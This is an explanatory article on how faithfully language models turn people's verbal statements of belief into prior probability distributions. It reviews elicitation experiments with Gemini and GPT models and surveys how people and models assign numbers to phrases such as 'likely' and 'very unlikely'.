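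The same gap affected the error σ. The speaker said that it had to be positive and that a value "around 15" seemed plausible, and Gemini returned HalfNormal(15). The 15 here is the standard deviation of the full normal curve before the half below zero is removed, not the centre of the resulting distribution. The half-normal peaks at zero and has a median of 0.674 × 15, or about 10. It gives 26% probability to values below 5 and only 19% to values between 12 and 18. Someone who glanced at the parameters would see the speaker's own number and might assume the translation was right.

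Gemini could handle a statement that fit one of the distributions on the menu, as it did for the intercept α. The speaker thought α was "probably around 0" but could reasonably be as low as −25 or as high as 25. Gemini returned Normal(0, 12.5), which puts the limits two standard deviations from the mean, with about 95% of the probability between them. In a second experiment, Huang put all the beliefs into one passage and wrote that α could be "anywhere between" the limits. Gemini then returned Uniform(−25, 25). This rules out an intercept of 26 and makes 24 as plausible as 0, so it doesn't reflect the belief that α is "probably around 0".

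Letting the model choose from more distribution families would remove some of these errors. For example, *OpenEstimate* (2025), which tests how well language models estimate real-world quantities, offers a lognormal distribution for strictly positive variables.

### Why the posteriors matched anyway

Huang fitted the line to 100 simulated data points, once with Gemini's priors and once with very wide priors he chose by hand. The true slope was 1.8, and its posterior mean was 1.829 with Gemini's priors and 1.827 with his own. He concludes that a language model can act as a reliable "prior elicitation expert", though he notes that the data overwhelmed the differences between the priors.

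That second observation undermines the conclusion. With the wide priors, the slope's posterior had a standard deviation of 0.051, so the data alone supply a precision of about 1/0.051² = 384. Normal(2, 1) has a precision of 1. Averaging the two means by precision gives

(384 × 1.827 + 1 × 2)/385 = 1.827.

Now suppose Gemini had misread the speaker completely and returned Normal(−2, 1), a strong belief that the slope is negative. The posterior mean would be

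(384 × 1.827 − 1 × 2)/385 = 1.817.

This would still look like a success when compared with the true value of 1.8. With 100 data points, almost any prior would pass that comparison, so the match is not evidence that the priors were faithful to the text.

The differences would appear with less data. If a few noisy points gave a slope estimate of 6 with a standard deviation of 2, two priors drawn from the same sentences would lead to different posterior means, 2.8 for Normal(2, 1) and about 4.1 for Exponential(0.5).

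### When the text gives the whole answer, or almost none of it

Capstick and colleagues ran a more controlled test in AutoElicit. In their made-up prediction task, the target is 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ plus a little noise. The prompt labels the three inputs only "feature 0", "feature 1" and "feature 2", so the model can't use knowledge of the subject. In the main version, the prompt also includes the full equation. A faithful prior should have means of 2, −1 and 1 and very small standard deviations, and GPT-3.5-turbo returned roughly that.

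Capstick and colleagues score the priors by prediction error. After five examples, the squared error was about ten times lower than with a Normal(0, 1) prior on each weight. After 20 examples, the advantage had disappeared. Prediction error usually measures accuracy, but here it also indicates how well the prior matches the statement, because the statement is true and is the model's only source of information.

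Copying three coefficients from an equation is easy. In an appendix, Capstick and colleagues made the task harder by giving GPT-3.5-turbo less information. The shortest description was only "The target is linear in features". The second added that the target rises by 2 when feature 0 rises by 1. The third and fourth added the effects of features 1 and 2, respectively, and the last gave the equation.

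The shortest description says nothing about the size or direction of any effect. Capstick and colleagues thought the model might respond with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1. Instead, it returned these values, averaged over 100 versions of the prompt:

| | True weight | Mean of the prior | Standard deviation of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Feature 1 | −1 | −0.32 | 0.08 |
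| Feature 2 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.14 |

The true weight of feature 0 is (2 − 0.50)/0.12 = 12.5 standard deviations from the mean, so it is practically impossible under this prior. The prior gave worse predictions than Normal(0, 1). The model had produced precise beliefs that nobody had stated. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it told the model to "guess" a mean and a standard deviation for each feature and did not mention that it could leave a belief unspecified.

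Describing one true relationship reduced the squared error by a factor of about 100, and later additions helped less. Each time the researchers described a feature, its prior moved to match the description. The equation produced better priors than the description that listed the same three effects in words. GPT-3.5-turbo evidently extracted coefficients better from a formula than from a sentence.

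GPT-4o also returned narrow distributions when the prompt gave it no useful information. In *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, Yue Gong and Raul Castro Fernandez asked it for a normal distribution over the correlation between two variables. In one test, they named the variables with random strings such as "abc123". All 50 replies had a mean of exactly 0, which is sensible, but 46 had a standard deviation of 0.1. That puts 95% of the probability between −0.2 and 0.2, although a correlation can be anything from −1 to 1.

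GPT-4o gave the same standard deviation, 0.1, for 74% of 2,096 real pairs of variables with meaningful descriptions. Gong and Castro Fernandez suggest that the model may have reported how much a correlation would vary between samples, rather than the uncertainty about the correlation itself. If two variables are unrelated, the correlation in a sample of n cases has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is about 0.1 when n is 100. A user cannot tell from the reply which of the two quantities the 0.1 represents.

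Newer models seem to handle missing information better. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 for priors on the weights of prediction models. When they replaced all the feature names and descriptions with neutral text, Opus returned Normal(0, 1) for every weight on every attempt, which is what Capstick and colleagues had hoped to get from GPT-3.5-turbo. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, also returned means at or near zero, with standard deviations mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. The prompts differed from those in AutoElicit, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone.

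### Direction is easier to get right than size

Capstick and colleagues also tested whether an expert's remarks change the priors on a real task. When they added the three sentences about urinary tract infections to the prompt, the priors for previous infections, waking at night and using the bathroom all moved upwards, as the sentences implied they should.

This is a fairly weak test of faithfulness, because a small shift and an enormous one would both pass. GPT-3.5-turbo's priors for these measurements also had positive medians before the researchers added the remarks, so the remarks mainly agreed with the existing priors. A remark that contradicted those priors would have been more informative.

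A prior invented without any information about signs can still have the right ones by chance. In AutoElicit, GPT-3.5-turbo was told only that the target was linear, and it returned three means with the correct signs (positive, negative and positive). This prior would have passed a test of direction, even though it was worse than Normal(0, 1). Three signs chosen by coin flips would all be right one time in eight. Zou and Liu found something similar when they removed the feature names and forbade means of zero. The replies followed a fixed pattern based on each feature's position in the list, and the signs were right 52% of the time.

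Even when a text contains useful information, a model may infer the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. Zou and Liu described three situations to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, such as the pressure drop in a pipe, without giving the formulas. The model's weights had the right sign for every relevant variable and a mean of exactly zero for every irrelevant one, but the sizes were wrong. Nobody had stated a belief about these weights, so this tests only the model's accuracy.

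One reason for wrong sizes is that a weight in a prediction model differs from what people usually mean by an effect. Each weight describes how the prediction changes when one measurement changes and the others stay the same. Zou and Liu found that language models tend to report the effect of each measurement on its own. On one set of Californian housing data, this accounted for 97% of the squared distance between the language models' means and the true weights.

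The infection sentences have the same problem. People who get up to use the bathroom also wake more often, so the two measurements overlap. An expert can correctly say that infected people wake more at night, but waking might add nothing to a prediction model that already includes how often someone used the bathroom. The weight on waking could then be zero or even negative. A positive prior matches the direction in the expert's sentence, but the sentence does not strictly imply a positive weight.

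A model's priors may also depend more on the names of the variables than on the text that describes them. Zou and Liu kept the feature names for 28 prediction problems but shuffled the one-line descriptions so that each name had the wrong description. On 17 of the problems, the priors hardly changed. When the names carried no meaning, as in a dataset whose features are called X1 to X8, the priors followed the shuffled descriptions. Ignoring an obviously misplaced description may be sensible, but a user who gives a familiar name an unusual definition could get a prior for the familiar meaning.

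### Do models know what their parameters imply?

To translate "very unlikely to be greater than 10" into a normal distribution, a model has to estimate how much probability each candidate distribution puts above 10. Paruchuri, Garrison and colleagues (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, tested this skill in GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. They gave each model distributions from 12 families, with their parameters, and asked where a value fell in a distribution or how much probability lay between two values. The questions don't depend on anyone's beliefs or on facts about the world, so the test measures a skill that faithful translation needs.

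The models were poor at estimating percentiles and probabilities. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's percentiles were off by an average of 15 percentage points and GPT-3.5-Turbo's by 26. An error of 15 points could mean placing a value at the 84th percentile when it belongs at the 99th. For probabilities between two values, the average errors ranged from 19 points for Gemini to 33 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

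The errors depended heavily on the distribution family. The best average errors for percentiles were 0.5 points for uniform distributions and 2.3 for normal ones. Skewed families such as the lognormal were much harder. In distributions with very long tails, the models often placed values at too high a percentile, which means they underestimated how common extreme values are. Adding one worked example from the same distribution more than halved the average error.

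These models are now old, and statistical software can calculate any of these probabilities exactly. Still, the results suggest caution in expanding Huang's limited choice of distributions. The lognormal suits positive quantities better than the normal does, but models in 2024 handled its parameters less accurately.

A model can also state parameters correctly without being able to use them. In AutoElicit, GPT-3.5-turbo put the coefficients of the equation it was given into its priors. But when Capstick and colleagues gave it the same equation and asked it to predict the target for new inputs, it made large errors and tended to avoid negative answers.

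Later studies found a similar gap when models draw random values. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) described distributions to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For five of the six families, it named the family and parameters correctly at least 90% of the time, but its samples did not follow the distributions. When the prompt specified a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Larger models that had not been trained for the task did no better overall. A few hours of training to match target distributions lowered that 0.678 to 0.041.

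Larger models have this problem too. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, struggled to generate random numbers from stated distributions. The evidence is somewhat mixed, since *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) found that some models produced samples close to the intended distribution. The models' results on the paper's wider set of tasks also depended on how the possible outcomes were written in the prompt.

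Poor sampling is a problem for methods that build a distribution from a model's numerical answers, such as LLM Processes, but not when a model only has to return a and b. With the former, a model that can describe a speaker's belief correctly could still give answers that form a different distribution.

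## What numbers do people mean by words such as "likely"?

Whether Gemini's distribution fits "very unlikely to be greater than 10" depends on how much probability the phrase allows. Researchers have asked people to put numbers on phrases like this for more than half a century. The averages are fairly steady from group to group, but individuals disagree a great deal, and one person may read the same phrase differently in two contexts. Because this research measures what people mean, it can help show whether a distribution is faithful to a stated belief, but not whether the distribution is accurate.

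In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds he had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls answering 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

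In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark followed this up with a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. He counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 percentage points of the most common one. "Probably", "likely" and "unlikely" met this standard, but "possibly" and "serious possibility" did not.

### Averages and disagreement

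Later reviews combined many such surveys. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) tabulated the average probabilities that students, physicians, science writers and others assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 studies and found that the averages for 35 phrases were spread roughly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". For 29 of the 35, though, the studies differed by more than chance would explain.

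Averages can mislead near the ends of the scale, as with the 7% average for "impossible". Nobody can answer below 0% to offset a few stray high answers, so those answers pull the average up. Mosteller and Youtz put the same word at 1%.

The table below gives typical values for eight phrases. The averages come from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which merged the results of Vogel and colleagues with three earlier studies. The next column shows the range within 10 points of the most common answer among Wark's analysts, and the share of answers in that range. The last column gives the middle half of the answers in a more recent survey, the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*.

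| Phrase | Average | Wark's analysts | Illinois survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 80–100% (99% of answers) | 90–98% |
| Very likely | 85% | 80–100% (80%)* | 80–95%* |
| Probable | 68% | 65–85% (90%) | 60–75% |
| Likely | 66% | 60–80% (83%) | 65–75% |
| Toss-up, or about even | 50% | – | 50% |
| Possible | 46% | 40–60% (53%) | – |
| Unlikely | 20% | 10–30% (80%) | – |
| Very unlikely | 12% | – | 5–10%* |

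*These surveys used "highly" instead of "very".

The middle half of the answers leaves out the people who disagree most. Vogel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people took "likely" to mean values from 50% to 95%. People tend to agree more on the order of the phrases than on the numbers they stand for.

Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" or a negation to a word roughly halves its distance from the nearest end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points from certainty, then "very likely" is 15 points from certainty, at 85%, and "unlikely" is 15 points from zero, at 15%. "Very unlikely" halves the distance again, to 7.5%.

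By this rule, "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, so someone who subtracts one from 100 to get the other will overestimate it by 15 points. The human averages fit the rule well. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) calculates from Mosteller and Youtz's figures that "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 15 points less than 100, and "very likely" and "very unlikely" to 7 points less.

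### One person's phrase covers a range

Some of the spread in these surveys comes from differences between people, but a phrase is also vague to each person who uses it. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) tested this by showing people pairs of spinners, each representing a different probability. For each pair, people chose the spinner that a phrase described better and rated how much better the phrase fit it.

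The researchers used these choices to build a membership function for each person and phrase. It gives every probability p a value μ(p) from 0 (the phrase doesn't apply at all) to 1 (it fits perfectly). This function isn't a probability distribution, because the area under it need not be 1. A phrase can also fit several probabilities perfectly.

Suppose that, for one speaker, the membership of "likely" rises in a straight line from 0 at 50% to 1 at 70%, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 95%. Asked for one number, this speaker would probably say 70%. Asked for every value that fits at least half as well as the best one, the same speaker would say 60% to 82.5%. An average of all the probabilities, weighted by membership, is

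∫ p μ(p) dp / ∫ μ(p) dp = (0.50 + 0.70 + 0.95)/3 ≈ 0.72.

All three answers describe one unchanged meaning, so a survey's results depend partly on which of them it requests.

Wallsten and colleagues also asked directly for the lowest and highest probability that each phrase could represent. The typical range was about 10 points wide for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995), a review of this research, reports that even the shape of the function varies. In one experiment, two thirds of the functions for "unlikely" had a peak, so some probabilities were too low for the word. Another quarter fell steadily as the probability rose, so for those people the word always fitted lower probabilities better.

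Communication still works some of the time. In a betting experiment that Budescu and Wallsten describe, forecasters chose their own phrases to express probabilities. In about half the cases, according to the listener's membership function, the forecaster's phrase either fit the intended probability perfectly or fit it better than any of the forecaster's other phrases.

### Why "possible" has no stable value

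Kent noticed that people use "possible" in two ways. The first covers everything that is neither certain nor impossible. In his example, any of ten horses in a race could possibly win, including one with three legs. The second ranks below "probable" and means a fairly low chance, perhaps under 40%, 30% or 20%. Adding an adjective such as "serious" then raises the implied chance by an unknown amount.

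The first sense has no central value. Someone who uses "possible" this way and has to give a number may choose 50% because it is the middle of the scale. Wark's method had the same effect. When someone answered with a range, he recorded its midpoint, so a reply of "10 to 90" counted as 50, as he points out. Some of the answers in the 50% peak for "possibly" may therefore have come from people who were refusing to name any odds.

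Mosteller and Youtz found stable averages except for "possible", which had distinctly different meanings for different people. Petridis and colleagues describe the human answers for "possible" as split between values near zero and values near 50%, and their benchmark average of 37% is close to neither group. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, give an average of 42% and a range from 17% to 89% for the word.

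A speaker who says a slope is "possibly" above 5 has ruled out very little, because almost any distribution that gives values above 5 a real chance fits the remark.

### Context changes the number

People read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. Budescu and Wallsten describe an experiment in which professional weather forecasters read "chance" as 39% when it referred to a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, but as 18% when it referred to severe, life-threatening effects from a flu shot. The forecasters were probably mixing the meaning of the word with what they already knew about ankles and vaccines.

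Severity can have the opposite effect. Ulmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read "possible" as more likely when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. One explanation is politeness. Teigen (2022) explains in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* that a doctor may soften bad news by saying "possibly" while thinking "probably", and that patients often correct for this. In the flu-shot example, the event was both severe and rare, and its low base rate evidently mattered more than its severity.

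People can disagree more about what number a phrase means when they see it in context. Budescu and Wallsten report a study in which political forecasters translated 14 phrases into numbers, first alone and then inside paragraphs from their own organisation's reports. For most phrases, the forecasters disagreed more when they saw the paragraphs. Wark found that the most common answers barely changed when he put phrases into sentences, so context may widen the spread of answers without shifting the centre much.

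Negative wording also makes readings less consistent. Teigen cites a study in which people translated "not certain" into probabilities ranging from 5% to 70%. Negative wording changes what listeners conclude, too, even when they infer the same probability. In an experiment by Teigen and Brun, people advised a migraine patient about a new treatment. Nearly all recommended it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when told it was "quite uncertain" that it would help. People took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30% to 35%. A probability distribution can represent that number, but not the recommendation implied by the wording.

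### "I am fairly confident" and "it is fairly likely"

People tend to use these phrases for different kinds of uncertainty. According to research that Teigen reviews, "confident" and "sure" usually describe a speaker's own knowledge, while "likely" and "chance" more often describe frequencies and other facts outside the speaker. People also give different numbers depending on the phrase. Those who said "I am 70% certain" that someone would win a race also said that "it is 60% certain".

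Duan and colleagues list "fairly confident" at 76% and "fairly likely" at 66%. These figures are only loosely comparable, because they appear to come from separate studies. The figure for "fairly confident" seems to have started as a rating on a seven-point scale, which Duan and colleagues converted to a probability.

For someone building a distribution, the more important difference is what the number applies to. "It is fairly likely to land heads" describes the next flip of a coin, so it sets the mean of a Beta distribution at about 0.66. "I am fairly confident that it favours heads" gives a probability of about 76% that the bias is above one half, but leaves the size of the bias open. Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 0.67, and Beta(53.5, 46.5), which describes a coin that is almost certainly near fair, both roughly match that 76%. A program that looks up "fairly confident" in a table and uses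 the result as the chance of heads would therefore produce the wrong distribution, even if the number in the table were correct.

### Official scales

An organisation can try to remove the ambiguity by decree. Kent and a colleague first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to them, but found the distinctions too fine for the evidence they had. They then started from the numbers and settled on five levels:

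- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5.

They reserved "possible" for cases where nobody could estimate the odds. Some colleagues thought the chart made words seem more precise than they were, and Kent dropped the idea of printing it in every estimate.

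Several organisations have since adopted scales of their own. Teigen compares those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), NATO and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). They give different ranges to the same words:

| Phrase | IPCC | NATO | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | over 90%* | 90–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 60–90% | 66–90% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–40% | 10–33% |
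| Very unlikely | 0–10% | under 10%* | 5–10% |

*NATO uses "highly" instead of "very".

In the IPCC's scheme, an event with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". Most people would expect a writer who says only "likely" to mean a lower probability.

Readers often ignore such definitions unless the numbers are in front of them. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the scale that American intelligence agencies use, in which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, in an online experiment with 924 people. Without guidance, 32% of interpretations agreed with the scale on average. When the text put the range in brackets after each phrase, agreement rose to 66%. Offering the scale in a separate window, or in a note that appeared under the cursor, did not substantially improve agreement.

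Even people who use a scale at work don't always apply it to other subjects. The forecasters who read "chance" as 39% in a question about an ankle and 18% in one about a flu shot worked under a US National Weather Service rule that reserved the word for a 30% to 50% probability of rain. Some scales also differ too much from ordinary usage. Teigen mentions a proposal to call any medical risk above 1% "high", although students and doctors take a "high risk" to mean about 40% to 50%.

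A scale works better if it is based on how people use the words. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) derived ranges from people's own readings of the IPCC's phrases, and readers understood the resulting scale better than the official one. Some evidence also supports using a short list of standard terms. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a review of medical studies, identified five terms that lay people and health professionals interpreted reliably.

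Official scales are of limited use for translating an ordinary person's belief. A speaker who has never seen the IPCC's table can't have been using its definitions, so applying it to their words would give consistent numbers, but not necessarily the ones they meant.

### From one sentence to several distributions

Huang's speaker guessed a slope "around 1.5 or 2" and thought it "very unlikely" to exceed 10. A log-normal distribution would suit this belief, but it was not among Gemini's options. The logarithm of a log-normal quantity follows a normal distribution, whose standard deviation σ sets the spread.

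Suppose the best guess means a median of 1.75. The spread then depends only on the probability p that the speaker gives to values above 10:

σ = (ln 10 − ln 1.75)/z = 1.743/z,

where z is the point on a standard normal curve that leaves a share p above it. Here are three reasonable readings of "very unlikely":

| "Very unlikely" means | z | σ | 97.5% quantile | Probability above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
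| 2% | 2.05 | 0.85 | 9 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 1.06 | 14 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.36 | 25 | 3.7% |

The three distributions come from the same sentence and have the same median, but the probability of a slope above 20 is about 18 times higher under the last than under the first. That difference could matter a lot if a large slope would have bad consequences.

All three readings fall within the IPCC's range for "very unlikely", and the survey average of 12% is higher than any of them. If the speaker meant 20%, the top of the American intelligence scale's range for the phrase, the 97.5% quantile would be about 100. The speaker may also have meant much less than 2%. Research described in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* found that people often use "unlikely" for outcomes that never happen. Someone who uses the word this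 way may have picked 10 because it was beyond anything they expected to see.

The phrase "around 1.5 or 2" is also ambiguous. If the speaker meant the peak of the curve rather than the median, and "very unlikely" means 5%, σ falls to 0.73 and the median rises to 3.0. If they meant the mean, the 5% and 10% readings are impossible, because no log-normal distribution with a mean of 1.75 puts more than about 3% probability on values above 10.

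Asking for numbers instead of words would help, but perhaps less than one might hope. Teigen describes a study in which software developers estimated how long tasks would take. Their intervals were equally wide whether the researchers asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence.

Some answers are still unacceptable. Gemini's Normal(2, 1), for example, gives slopes above 10 far less probability than any reading in the table does. But if one model returned a log-normal with σ = 0.9 and another returned one with σ = 1.3, the sentence alone would give no reason to prefer either.

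The speaker might not be able to choose between 2%, 5% and 10%. Budescu and Wallsten assume that nearly every expression of uncertainty is vague in the mind of the person who uses it, and that people narrow it to a single number only when a task requires it. On this view, the intended belief may be a range of distributions. Averaging the three log-normals would be convenient for calculation and would put the probability of a slope above 10 at 5.7%, but Budescu and Wallsten object to treating vagueness as a precise distribution over probabilities. The speaker never said that the three readings were equally good, and may not have thought about the difference until someone asked.

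## What numbers do language models give to the same words?

To turn "very unlikely to exceed 10" into a distribution, a model has to assign a number to the phrase, even if the speaker had none in mind. Researchers have measured these numbers, mostly by giving models a phrase and asking for a percentage. On average, models rank the phrases in the same order as people do and give them similar numbers, usually a few points higher. But a large model tends to give the same number every time, while the numbers people give vary widely from person to person. None of the studies described here compared a model's number with what a particular speaker meant.

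### Eleven phrases and 19 models

In August 2026, Petridis and colleagues published a test of 11 phrases, from "impossible" to "certain". The 19 models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several small downloadable models. In the basic prompt, the researchers gave a phrase on its own and asked for the probability that the event it described would happen, as a whole number from 0 to 100. They defined 0 and 100 because some models had reversed the scale in early trials. They sent each prompt ten times and left the models on their default settings, as most users do.

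They compared the models' answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people, so the test shows whether models follow common usage. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do and gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly the same numbers, with hardly any variation between models.

The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. This gap depends partly on the benchmark, since people averaged 46% in the table that Duan and colleagues compiled. Some people also read the word as about 50%, which is close to the models' average.

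Apart from the three fixed points, models gave higher numbers than people to both positive and negative phrases. The sums of opposite phrases give an idea of how much higher:

| Pair of phrases | Sum for models | Sum for people |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible + certain | 100 | 98 |
| Very unlikely + very likely | 96 | 93 |
| Improbable + probable | 91 | 84 |
| Unlikely + likely | 96 | 85 |

The models' sums are closer to 100 than those in ordinary usage. The sum for "unlikely" and "likely" is 11 points higher in models, so the models rate each word about 5 points too high on average. An error of that size can noticeably change a distribution. If a speaker calls values above some limit "unlikely", reading the word as 20% instead of 15% makes a normal curve with a fixed centre about 23% wider.

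Petridis and colleagues found that models rated both negative and positive phrases too high. The excess for "unlikely" and "improbable" was larger than the excess for "likely" and "probable" by only 2.1 points on average, with a p-value of about 0.05. This means a difference at least that large would appear about one time in 20 even if models treated both kinds of phrase alike. The median difference was just 0.9 points, and it was no longer significant when the researchers also asked for reasons. In the body of the paper, they call the extra bias suggestive rather than established, but in the abstract they make a stronger claim than their tests support, describing models as "diverging systematically at the negative end".

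### Asking for reasons

Most models' own answers varied less with a second prompt, which called for a reason of three or four sentences as well as the number. For "very unlikely", for example, the variation fell for every model whose answers had varied substantially. But the differences between models grew, and a few small models, such as Qwen-14B and Llama3-8B, gave answers further from people's for "possible" and "probable".

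These results are compatible because a model can become more consistent without moving closer to the others. Suppose one model's answers for "probable" range from 60% to 80% and another's from 65% to 85%. If asking for reasons leads the first to settle on 62% and the second on 82%, each is more consistent, but the gap between their averages grows from 5 points to 20. Petridis and colleagues suggest that explaining an answer stabilises a model's own interpretation without correcting it. A phrase on its own can be interpreted in many ways, so different models may well settle on different interpretations.

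They did not test this explanation directly, and the prompt's design makes it harder to judge. The template put the number before the reason, so if a model followed that order, the written reason came too late to make the answer more stable. The request for a reason may still have done so, perhaps by leading the model to choose numbers that are easy to defend.

Asking for reasons also caused some strange errors. GPT-5.4-nano usually handled "impossible" well, but when asked for reasons, it gave some answers near zero, others of 50% and at least one of 90%. GPT-OSS-20B once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it estimated how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing.

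Several larger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, varied more in their numbers for "possible" when they gave reasons. They may have been switching between the two senses people give the word, but ten answers per model are too few to show whether the numbers formed two groups.

### From a number to a word and back

A third test checked whether models use phrases consistently. Petridis and colleagues gave a model a number between 0 and 100 and asked for a phrase to describe it. In a separate prompt, they gave the model that phrase and asked for a number. If a model turns 43 into "about even" and "about even" into 50, the round-trip error is 7 points. Each model made 150 round trips.

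Some error is unavoidable because a model has a limited set of phrases. If it returns only k different numbers, its average error is smallest when they are evenly spaced, so that each covers a range 100/k wide. The starting number is then, on average, a quarter of that width from the nearest available answer, so the minimum average error is 25/k points, or 2.5 points with ten numbers.

At the other extreme, two unrelated numbers between 0 and 100 differ by 33 points on average. But a model that ignored the starting number and always returned 50 would have an average error of 25 points, so 25 is the more useful standard.

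| Model | Average error | Minimum error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 26.8 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 27.7 | 2.1 |

Larger models generally did better, even within one family. Gemma4 26B had an average error of 7.6, far lower than the 8B version's. The smaller Gemma was also especially inconsistent, typically using about three different phrases in five attempts at the same number, whereas GPT-5.4 nearly always used the same phrase each time.

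The last three models in the table and Qwen-14B did worse than a constant answer of 50. To test whether their answers were related to the starting numbers, the researchers shuffled each model's answers 5,000 times and recalculated the error. Mistral-7B was the only model whose real answers were no better than its shuffled ones by any of the researchers' standards, though Llama3-8B was borderline. GPT-5.4-nano's answers did depend on the starting numbers, but it made enough large errors to do worse than the constant.

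This test doesn't show whether a model understands words as people do, because a model that called 40% "likely" and read "likely" as 40% would have no error.

### Sentences, pronouns and Chinese

People read a phrase differently in different contexts, which a test of bare phrases misses. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) had already tested 17 phrases in sentences. One prompt gave the statement "They will probably launch before us" and asked how probable the model thought it was that they would. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Llama 2 models and ERNIE-4, which the Chinese company Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text. They compared the models' answers with those of the 123 people in the University of Illinois survey.

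GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's for 11 of the 17 phrases, and GPT-4's for 12. Both models matched people on "about even", and GPT-4 also matched them on "almost certain" and "highly likely". The gaps were larger for more moderate phrases. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) reports that "likely" means 80% to chatbots and 65% to people.

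That gap is bigger than Petridis and colleagues' sums suggest for newer models, but the two tests used different questions. Tang and colleagues asked the model for its own prediction, so its answer could include its view of the event.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave less varied answers when the sentence was about "he" or "she" than when its subject was neutral. For "highly likely" and "improbable", some sets of answers had the same number for all ten sentences. Whether the pronoun was "he" or "she" made almost no difference. Ballon reports in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an article from the researchers' institute, that the researchers suspect sentences with gendered subjects are more formulaic in the training text. But the sentences with pronouns were also all about personal habits, such as taking the bus to work, while the neutral ones ranged from film festivals to military airfields. The narrower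 subject matter might explain the uniform answers.

Translating the prompts into Chinese changed the median for "highly likely" by 10 points in both GPT models. The median for "we doubt" changed by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. ERNIE-4's median for the Chinese version also differed by 40 points from the median among people surveyed in English. Translation may explain much of this, because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect", so a sentence that expresses disbelief in English could express belief in Chinese.

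### Reading a phrase is different from using it

The 80% figure in Kejriwal's article is the number a model gives when it reads "likely" in someone else's statement, despite the headline that chatbots "mean 80% when they say 'likely'". Translating a speaker's belief into a probability depends on how the model reads such words. Some alarming results are about a separate question, which is how models use these words in their own answers.

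Duan and colleagues list the most striking values, 0.355 for "very likely" and 0.000 for "likely" in GPT-4o, compared with 0.853 and 0.655 for people. If these were the probabilities GPT-4o assigns to the words, it would interpret "likely" as meaning that an event never happens. That would be hard to reconcile with its average round-trip error of only 7 points.

Duan and colleagues did not ask GPT-4o what the phrases meant. They had it answer science exam questions and include phrases of uncertainty in its answers, then checked which answers were correct. Their method, VOCAL, assigns each phrase the value that best predicts correctness. Suppose a phrase appears on its own in n answers, of which r are right. VOCAL chooses the value c that minimises

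−r log c − (n − r) log(1 − c),

and the minimum is at c = r/n, the share of right answers. A value of zero for "likely" therefore suggests that GPT-4o was wrong when it used the word, perhaps in only a handful of answers. It might say "likely" mainly when a question is hard and "sure" when it is easy.

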